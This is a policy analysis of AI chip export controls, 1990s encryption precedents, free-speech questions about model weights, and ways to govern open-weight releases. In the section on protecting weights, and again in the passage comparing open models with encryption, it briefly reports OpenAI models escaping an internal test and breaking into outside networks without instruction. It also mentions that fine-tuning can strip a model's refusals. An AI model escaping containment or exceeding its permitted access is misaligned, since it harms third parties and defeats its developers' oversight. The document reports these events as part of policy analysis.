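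Washington's record supports part of this complaint. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. The department added Megaspeed on 23 November, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. Faster action under the existing rules might have stopped any illegal resale of chips much earlier, but stopping the ordinary rental of chips to Chinese companies required a new rule because such rentals were legal.

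### Enforcement and cost

Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, but a Chinese parent company can hide behind several layers of shell companies. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out robust checks. It has also threatened to respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system.

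The rule is probably easiest to enforce against the largest users. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 32,000 chips in the training example would need roughly 40 megawatts and a supplier willing to sell thousands of servers. BIS and the host government would almost certainly notice a site of that size, though they would still have to identify the real customer. A cluster at the threshold draws about one megawatt and would be hard to distinguish from the other tenants of a large data centre.

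BIS also tried to stop companies from getting around the rule by having their own chips made. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country subject to the licence requirement. A Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will therefore find it harder to have its own design made in a third country.

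The rule also burdens companies with no Chinese customers. Garekar describes a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, in which local and other non-American operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was discussing the scope of the rule with the United States and wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. BIS could reply that American companies are easier to supervise and that the reporting condition lets it track their chips. That is a fair reason to treat them differently, but a Singaporean operator that has done nothing wrong will still lose money while it waits for a licence. The amount will depend mostly on how quickly BIS decides applications.

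The department imposed the changes without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It had some reason to act quickly, since advance notice would have given data centres and their Chinese customers time to sign contracts and import chips before the rule applied. The 90 days for existing services limit the disruption, but they also give Chinese developers time to finish some training runs.

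### A smaller set of country tiers

Tom's Hardware had called the planned measure a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The comparison is partly right, because the November rule again makes access to chips depend on where a buyer is located and where its parent company is headquartered. But the November rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement of 2025 with restrictions on named groups of countries. It restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and for D:5.

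| Buyer of advanced AI chips | 2025 rule | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Unlimited, after certification | No licence based on country |
| Indian company in India | Yearly allowance, then licences up to a national ceiling | No licence based on country |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Same as India | Licence |
| American cloud company in Singapore | Large share for approved operators | No licence based on country, if the exporter reports |
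| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence, presumed refused | Licence, also needed for large rentals |

Access to chips therefore depends on country tiers again, but fewer countries are at a disadvantage and there are no national quotas. India, Poland and Switzerland, which were in the middle tier in 2025, are now treated much like Germany, while Singapore and Brazil still face restrictions. The new tiers are also easier to change, since the Commerce Secretary can move a country down by adding it to the list.

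These groups do not determine who may have a model. A ministry in Singapore can download K3.1 Pro and run it on 24 H100s it already owns. If it has none, it can apply for a licence to import them, or rent 24 from an American cloud company in Singapore without a licence.

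## Encryption in the 1990s and the free-speech question for published weights

The United States has tried once before to keep easily copied software from foreign users. Until 2000 it let Americans use encryption of any strength but generally allowed only weakened versions to be exported, even though source code circulated publicly and foreign companies sold full-strength products. The dispute also led to the court cases that lawyers now cite on whether publishing model weights is a form of speech.

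### Strong encryption at home, weak encryption abroad

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
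| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

An intelligence agency with a thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in less than a day but would make no meaningful progress against 128-bit keys.

Before 1996 the State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which let companies export encryption with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted plans for products with "recovery features", which would let someone other than the user unlock the data. The controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), said that the spread of strong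 encryption would help foreign intelligence targets deny the government vital information.

Philip Zimmermann's free email-encryption program, PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for a possible export violation but dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already abroad.

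Under the 1996 Commerce rules, posting encryption source code online counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Commerce also denied encryption the exemptions that other software had for published material and for items already available from foreign sources. The rules did not cover printed source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but Commerce told him that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

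Foreign companies had meanwhile built their own encryption industry. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, covered 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The number of products doesn't measure their quality, but Wolfe argued in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* that the foreign ones were as good as American ones or better. If Wolfe was right, the controls cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from determined foreign buyers. The controls may still have slowed the spread of strong encryption among people who used whatever came with their software.

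### The liberalisation of 2000 and the conditions that remain

The government announced a new policy on 16 September 1999 and put it into force on 14 January 2000. It had lost an appeal in Bernstein's case that May, and the survey of foreign products had come out in June. Committees in both houses of Congress had also reported bills on encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most.

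Ordinary foreign companies and individuals gained the most from the new policy, which kept some controls. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) describes government review of products before sale, reports after export, and licensing for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

The agency wrote separate rules for open-source software (Federal Register, 2000). A programmer could publish source code without a licence by sending the government a copy or the internet address, but could not knowingly send the code to certain countries. This was a practical compromise, since a programmer cannot control who visits a public website.

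The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later relaxed the rule further. Under current section 742.15(b), published encryption source code is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but a publisher whose code uses "non-standard cryptography" must email the code's URL to BIS and a second official address. Non-standard cryptography means, roughly, methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The developer of a free mass-market app must classify it before publication can take it outside the EAR.

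BIS could therefore also attach conditions to the exclusion for published weights. But the encryption condition still in force takes a programmer a few minutes to meet and gives officials no power to refuse. The 1996 version required permission and led to years of litigation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, the exclusion for published material reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. A rule that made developers wait for permission to publish weights would therefore face much more serious objections than one that only required them to send an email.

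### What Bernstein and Junger decided

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a common example.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he would need a licence to export his academic paper on it, the source code or a set of instructions in English, though it later dropped its objection to the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

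The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges thought code was still protected even though it can also make a computer do something. They found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and had too few procedural safeguards. Limiting the rules to exports made no difference, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, and anything posted online could reach foreigners.

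Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is closer to supplying a tool than to speaking, because most people who receive the code want to encrypt messages, not discuss cryptography. Nelson accepted that Bernstein might still have a good claim about the particular academic uses of Snuffle.

The majority opinion is no longer binding, though lawyers can still borrow the panel's reasoning. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein then challenged the new rules. A government lawyer gave assurances that officials would not enforce several parts of them, and in 2003 the district judge dismissed the case without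 deciding whether the new rules were constitutional (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose because Junger wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that holding still binds federal courts in those four states. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations. It also said that national security can sometimes outweigh the interest in protected speech.

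The judges also said that a court should consider what code does when judging the regulation, but not use it to deny that code is speech. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". This test may matter more for model weights than the ruling that source code is speech.

### Are weights speech?

Source code was a fairly easy case because people write it and other people can read it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can read a model's behaviour from a printout of them. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers to a page.

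Supporters of protection can reply that the Sixth Circuit did not require a work to be widely readable. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, look for hidden flaws and build on the work, and a written description of the model is not enough for many of those purposes.

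Paradis goes further in Lawfare, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, restrictions would have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, expects most current proposals to fail that test because they regulate what AI systems may say. Barthold's argument fits a ban on certain kinds of answer better than a rule about weights. It would apply more directly to weights if officials decided whether to allow publication based on the opinions a model expressed.

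The opposing case starts from the difference between source code and object code, the version a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether object code deserves the same protection. Another essay in Lawfare treats weights as instructions to a machine, unlike Bernstein's human-readable program. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous abilities they provide, because the weights generally express nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code.

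The encryption cases give little support to that last claim, since one panel struck the rules down and the other court sent its case back to the lower court. A better example is a 2001 decision by another appeals court, the Second Circuit, which upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs on its website. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did.

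The argument that weights are functional rather than expressive seems stronger if we consider only the file. Most people who download GLM-5.3 want to use it, and they learn almost nothing from its individual numbers. But people also use weights to write, research and receive information, so a broad restriction could burden speech even if the file expresses nothing. This may be why Mark and Scher can argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) both that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights and that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint. A university that published a small model to illustrate a paper would have a much better First Amendment claim than a company offering a large one mainly as a product.

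First Amendment protection also depends on who publishes the weights. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Moonshot therefore could not use the amendment to defend a release from Beijing, but an American host or researcher could use it to challenge a restriction on sharing the same model in the United States.

### How foreign models affect the constitutional test

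A court could assume that weights deserve some protection and apply the Sixth Circuit's test without deciding what weights are. The government would then have to show what a restriction achieves, which makes foreign availability relevant to the constitutional question.

Suppose an American developer wants to publish a model about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, and officials refuse because criminals might use it. The developer could argue that the refusal would prevent little harm because criminals can already download GLM-5.3. If the model were instead far ahead of anything published, as Mythos Preview was in April, officials could show that the restriction would keep a new ability from attackers for some months.

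With a lag of four to seven months, the justification for a refusal could also expire. A refusal that was reasonable in January might be hard to defend in August, after a Chinese laboratory had published an equivalent model. Officials would therefore need to review old refusals as well as new applications. Developers whose models added least to what was already public would be the most likely to win in court.

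### What prior-restraint doctrine would demand

A control on publishing weights has to act before publication to be effective. In 2013, the State Department ordered a company called Defense Distributed to take down blueprints for a 3D-printed gun, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to Huang. The company later sued over what it called a prior restraint. The need to act early therefore pushes the government towards prior restraints, the kind of rule that courts trust least.

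A licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it has strict safeguards. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The licensing authority must decide within a short, fixed period, and a refused applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling. Under *Freedman*, the authority must also go to court itself and prove that the restriction is justified, though the justices have since disagreed about whether this applies to every licensing system. Officials also need clear criteria, because a court cannot usefully review a decision made with almost unlimited discretion.

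The encryption rules failed for several reasons. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. Ordinary export licensing would still be a poor model for weights, because the 2018 export-control act exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on judicial review. The voluntary framework of August 2026 is better on deadlines, but its criteria are secret.

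National security could justify a prior restraint without these procedures, but only in very rare cases. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Stewart wrote that to justify a restraint, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The release of a dangerous model could not be undone, but it would be much harder to prove that the damage was sure and immediate, since someone would still have to download the model and use it to cause harm. In *Bernstein*, the government did not argue that encryption met this standard.

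Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because leaving the protections out is riskier than including them. If the government includes them and courts later decide that weights are not speech, it will have lost some flexibility. If it leaves them out and courts decide that weights are speech, the whole system could be struck down, possibly just before a dangerous model is released. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, already sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

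Safeguards would also protect developers from officials who bear a grudge. In the 1990s, encryption companies told a National Research Council study that they had reason to keep quiet about their complaints because they depended on the export regulators. AI companies that rely on the White House's goodwill for a smooth launch are in a similar position. A fixed deadline and review by a judge would give them recourse, though it would not remove that pressure.

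The question is hypothetical as of December 2026. The June executive order's bar on mandatory licensing covers the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). But a president can revoke an executive order, and Congress could create a licensing system by statute.

### Where the comparison with encryption fails

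Opponents of restrictions often compare open-weight models with encryption. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only changes who can get it easily. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. Hosted commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so Hugging Face's investigators finished their work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Coin Center says this repeats the lesson of the first "Crypto War". The comparison is fair in that both technologies help defenders, who are worse off with only a weakened version.

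The comparison with encryption is much less persuasive on how easily others can make a replacement. A graduate student could write an encryption program using mathematics from published papers. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three months would take 32,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, before staff, data and failed experiments. Few organisations can spend that much, and fewer have the expertise to produce a frontier model.

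The encryption controls of the 1990s faced hundreds of products from 35 countries. A control on new frontier weights would face perhaps a dozen developers, whose large clusters are visible and depend on a few chip suppliers. If all of these developers stopped publishing weights, nobody could reproduce their next models from textbook knowledge alone. But any one of them could supply everyone by continuing to publish, and the strongest open-weight developers are now in China.

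Ciphers also stay useful longer than model weights. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s is still strong, so a foreign user who obtained one had little need for the next version, while a downloaded model falls behind within months. The United States could not have undone the spread of PGP by stopping later releases. If it stopped future releases of weights, existing copies would gradually become less useful compared with the frontier, but they would keep their abilities, including dangerous ones.

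Encryption software in the 1990s also ran on any personal computer, so once it was public, officials could not limit its use by restricting hardware, as they can now with AI chips.

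## What controlling model weights would require

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai plans to publish the weights of a new model in two weeks, and the model is as good at hacking as an American one that only approved partners can use. Governments could try to keep that ability from becoming widely available before, during or after the release, but the US government has no direct authority over most of the people who would have to act.

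| Measure | Who would have to act | Under whose law | What it could still do once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting closed weights from theft | The American developer | US | Nothing about the Shanghai model |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The laboratory, or outsiders using its hosted service | Chinese, or none if the testers are ordinary customers | Tell defenders what to prepare for |
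| Approval before publication | The Chinese government | Chinese | Delay the next version |
| Duties on download sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | The law of each site's country | Make casual downloads harder |
| Limits on hosted copies | Cloud and hosting companies | The law of each host's country | Shut out some users who have no chips |
| Controls on hardware | Chip sellers and data centres | Mostly US | Limit how widely people use the model |

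### Protecting closed weights from theft

The Shanghai laboratory trained its own model, so better security at American laboratories would not prevent this release. But if a thief published the restricted American weights, the restriction would stop working immediately, with no capability lag.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal model weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably keep out.

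| Level | Attackers | Rough effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

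RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and help from national-security agencies.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its strongest model, including limits like those in the Diffusion Rule on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic designed the measures to stop criminal groups and most other private attackers, but not the most capable state agencies or sophisticated insiders. The measures roughly match level 3, except that level 3 also protects against insiders.

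Outsiders have little independent evidence of how much has changed since then. A draft bill from June 2026 would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security protecting model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether those auditors will examine how well a company guards its weights.

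RAND described attackers by the human labour they could use, which AI has since made cheaper. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that a small gang may now manage what RAND expected of a larger one. Developers also have to contain their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another organisation's network without being instructed to, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

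### Testing a model before publication

Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro at least a week before it published their weights. If the Shanghai laboratory does the same, testers in other countries can buy access and examine the model before its weights are published, without anyone's permission.

Tests of a model as released would probably underestimate the danger, because people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals and train it further. OpenAI ran a more realistic test in 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI postponed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and measured the result. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Within weeks,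 DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that rises as better models are released. If each developer may publish a model 20 percent better at a dangerous task than the best public one, five such releases will multiply the ability by about 2.5, even though each step is small. Comparing a model with what is already public is still the right way to judge what one release adds, but a government also needs a fixed limit for abilities that defenders cannot yet cope with.

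A worrying result would give software companies and electric utilities up to two weeks' warning and foreign officials specific evidence to show Beijing, but it would not stop the Shanghai release.

### The American bills on approval before release

The White House already approves some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the public launch of GPT-5.6 formalised the practice. Three proposals in Congress would create legal powers to block dangerous models, though none had become law by early December 2026. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system to evaluate advanced models.

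Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. They had announced its main provisions in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three proposals. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing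 body, CAISI, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for testing. The July version required large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, including measures to protect weights from theft, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that unauthorised access to weights counted as a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the office advising on those orders would have many other duties, such as licensing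 the testers and reviewing incident reports.

Whether any of these proposals would cover open-weight models depends on how it defines "release" or "deployment". Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three does not mention open-weight or foreign models. Some earlier bills covered open releases explicitly. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never passed, defined "deploy" to include releasing an open-source model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later bill that would have prohibited deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer joined a federal evaluation programme and handed over code, training data and weights on request. Without such wording, a company could argue that uploading a model's weights for other people to run does not count as deploying it.

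The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* provides for oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress uses this phrase to invoke its constitutional power over trade, but the phrase does not by itself extend a bill to a laboratory that trains and publishes its models abroad. Congress could expressly require the Shanghai laboratory to get a licence before doing business in the United States, but American evaluators would still need Beijing's consent to work inside its offices. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That risk might deter an American developer from publishing weights, but a Chinese developer with no American assets could largely ignore it.

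The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a measured four to seven months, so open-weight developers would probably match today's best closed models long before then.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, unintentionally raises the question of whether developers could still publish model weights. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers can do this on their own servers but not on other people's. If the requirement applied to every copy, developers could not lawfully publish the weights. If it applied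 only to their own servers, it would not cover the copies they are unable to shut down.

Legislators also have to decide when a modified model needs a new review. The July FRONTIER Act left the definition of a "substantial modification" to the regulator. The European Commission's guidelines use a third of the original training compute as an indication that someone has become responsible for a modified model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. But someone could remove a trillion-weight model's refusals by training it on perhaps 50,000 tokens of examples. At 6 operations per weight per token, that takes 3 × 10^17 operations, about one hundred-millionth of the threshold. A compute threshold will therefore miss a person who only removes the safeguards, though it can identify a company that makes a model much more capable.

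Any American licensing system would also have to satisfy free-speech law, which is why Vagle wants protections in the statute from the start.

### Reaching a developer abroad

The EU's AI Act would apply to a laboratory in Paris. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Act's voluntary code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because monitoring is so difficult afterwards. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this would not remove copies elsewhere.

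The Chinese government has the equivalent authority over the Shanghai laboratory. It has drafted export licences for the largest open-weight models but promises to grant them automatically. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating President Xi's July praise of open source as settled policy. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to emphasising development and security equally, and Xi stressed both in the same speech.

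The United States can also restrict what foreign developers buy from American and allied companies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) identifies four: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory, and knowledge of how to build models. Hosted American models are arguably a fifth, because foreign developers can train on their answers.

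Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, which need less computing power, but it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Both sides could be right, since an efficient laboratory still does better with more chips. Just Security similarly expects export controls to gain time without deciding who leads in AI.

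All these controls have to work before or during training. Two weeks before release, the Shanghai laboratory has finished its model and needs only an internet connection to publish it. The United States could threaten to cut off the laboratory's supplies for its next model, but the laboratory might reasonably expect Washington to do that anyway.

### Download sites on the day of release

The laboratory will probably want to publish on Hugging Face, an American company's site. Congress could require such sites to withhold very large new models until the developer provides evidence of testing, and to remove a model when a regulator orders it. By 2025 the site held more than two million public models, too many for staff to examine each upload. But few models have hundreds of billions of weights, and software can easily identify those by size.

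A rule of this kind would be useful only if the site acted before the first download, because a takedown ordered the next morning would be too late. A user with a gigabit connection can copy Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, in a little over six hours. GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits takes about 20 minutes.

The laboratory could also release the weights through a Chinese site, or through a file-sharing network in which every downloader passes pieces on to others. American officials could not impose a holding period on either. A holding period might still deter casual misusers, as MacCarthy expects a ban would, but not a foreign government or a competent criminal group.

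Some proposals would instead require publishers to check who is downloading. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to make these checks, which would destroy open access without dealing with misuse inside the United States. The essay recommends assessing models one by one. That would suit the holding period better, because the site could release a harmless model to everyone without having to identify the millions of people who download ordinary ones.

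### Takedowns, hosted copies and hardware

Takedown requests can achieve little, as Meta found in 2023. It had given the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies and some did, but the model kept circulating. In the Shanghai example, the laboratory wants people to have the file, so it would not ask websites to remove it.

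Updates can't substitute for a takedown either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that developers can publish a safer version of an open model but can't guarantee that users will adopt it.

Governments could next forbid companies from hosting the model, although customers could move to a host in another country. Compliance would be fairly simple for a host like Fireworks, which knows which models it offers. But a cloud company that rents out bare machines often doesn't know what its customers are running, and would have to inspect private workloads to find out.

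Controls on hardware can still affect people who already have a model's weights. The November chip rule limits large foreign clusters that serve Chinese companies, but it was not meant to find small users running one model. To find such users, some researchers propose changing the chips. An AI chip could carry a secure processor that records what kind of work the chip has done and signs the record, a process called attestation. The chip could also block very large unauthorised jobs.

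*The Open Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, recommends letting anyone have the weights and using chips to enforce limits on how people use them. American or allied companies design most of the relevant chips, so the United States could make such features a condition of export. This would not affect chips already in use, and Chinese factories could make chips without the features.

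Small leaks of chips also matter more for running models than for training them. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which is far too few to train a 10^26-operation model in three months but enough to run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

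### What an agreement with China would have to settle

The Chinese government can stop the Shanghai release and the US government cannot, so an agreement between them would be more useful than most of the controls above, if they could agree on terms.

The two governments would first have to define which models their agreement covered. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would be familiar to both, but training compute is only a rough guide to ability, so the agreement would also need tests for specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Each government might hesitate to share its hardest hacking tests because they could reveal software flaws that it wants to keep secret.

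Negotiators would also have to decide whether giving copies to 50 selected companies counts as publication, and whether the limits cover modified versions of models that are already public. A six-month delay that gives defenders time to fix their software would be much easier for Chinese developers to accept than a permanent ban. The two governments would still need other countries to join, since a French or Korean laboratory could otherwise publish an equivalent model.

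A ban on publication is easier to verify than most arms-control commitments, because anyone can check whether a model is on a public website. Leaks would be harder to deal with. If an anonymous account posted the Shanghai model, experts could probably identify it by comparing its answers with those of the laboratory's hosted service, but they could not easily prove that the laboratory had leaked it on purpose. Each country would therefore want assurance that the other's laboratories protected their weights, so RAND's security levels would matter here too. Neither country would want foreign inspectors examining its laboratories' security.

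Inspectors would also need to test unreleased models without taking a copy. Confidential computing might allow this by running the tests inside a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read. The developer could load the weights, the inspectors could load their tests, and each would receive only the results. Both would have to trust the chip's maker, which for the most powerful chips is usually an American company.

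Gomes suggests an international institution with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. AI inspectors would have to track large clusters of chips instead. They could then verify limits on training, but not determine who had a copy of a finished model.

China has its own security reasons to limit dangerous releases, but its developers depend much more on publishing weights than the leading American developers do, so equal limits would hurt China more. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, perhaps access to chips. It would also have to change its own policy before it could promise China the same limits. In December 2026, no federal law let officials stop an American company from publishing a frontier model's weights, and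 the June executive order barred mandatory licensing.

Britain is now proposing a broader forum than the summit Presidents Trump and Xi held in Washington in late September. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so it would bring together the main publishers of open weights and several countries that want them. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. The four announced subjects do not include the publication of weights, but independent checks could include tests before an open release. A shared commitment to such tests seems a more realistic first step than a limit on publication.

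### Arguments against control

If developers stopped publishing strong models, researchers would be left with hosted ones, which are much harder to study. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that open models also let small language communities fine-tune a model for their own language. Supporters of control reply that approved researchers could have private access, and that older open models would remain available for most academic work. Private access risks a leak like LLaMA's, since each additional recipient could release the weights. Relying on older models is better, although some safety problems may appear only in the newest ones.

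Control would also concentrate power in the companies allowed to have the best models and the officials who choose those companies. High thresholds would spare small developers the cost of a licence, but they would not help an organisation that wants to use a restricted model and has no way to apply. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem. The secret framework of August 2026 provides neither, and the Office of Senator Gillibrand adds that unpredictable restrictions give businesses more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. This objection concerns how the administration has used its influence, and a clear statute could answer much of it.

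Gomes is most concerned about poorer countries. A 2024 study cited in the paper found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of those. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips. A government without a large cluster can still download a small open model, adapt it and run it on an ordinary server.

Gomes' figures leave out private and university clusters because they count only public clouds, but they are still good evidence that most countries cannot train a frontier model themselves. A restriction limited to the few most dangerous models would leave these countries with nearly all the models they use now. Subsidised hosted access could replace some of the models they lost, but it would not give them independence.

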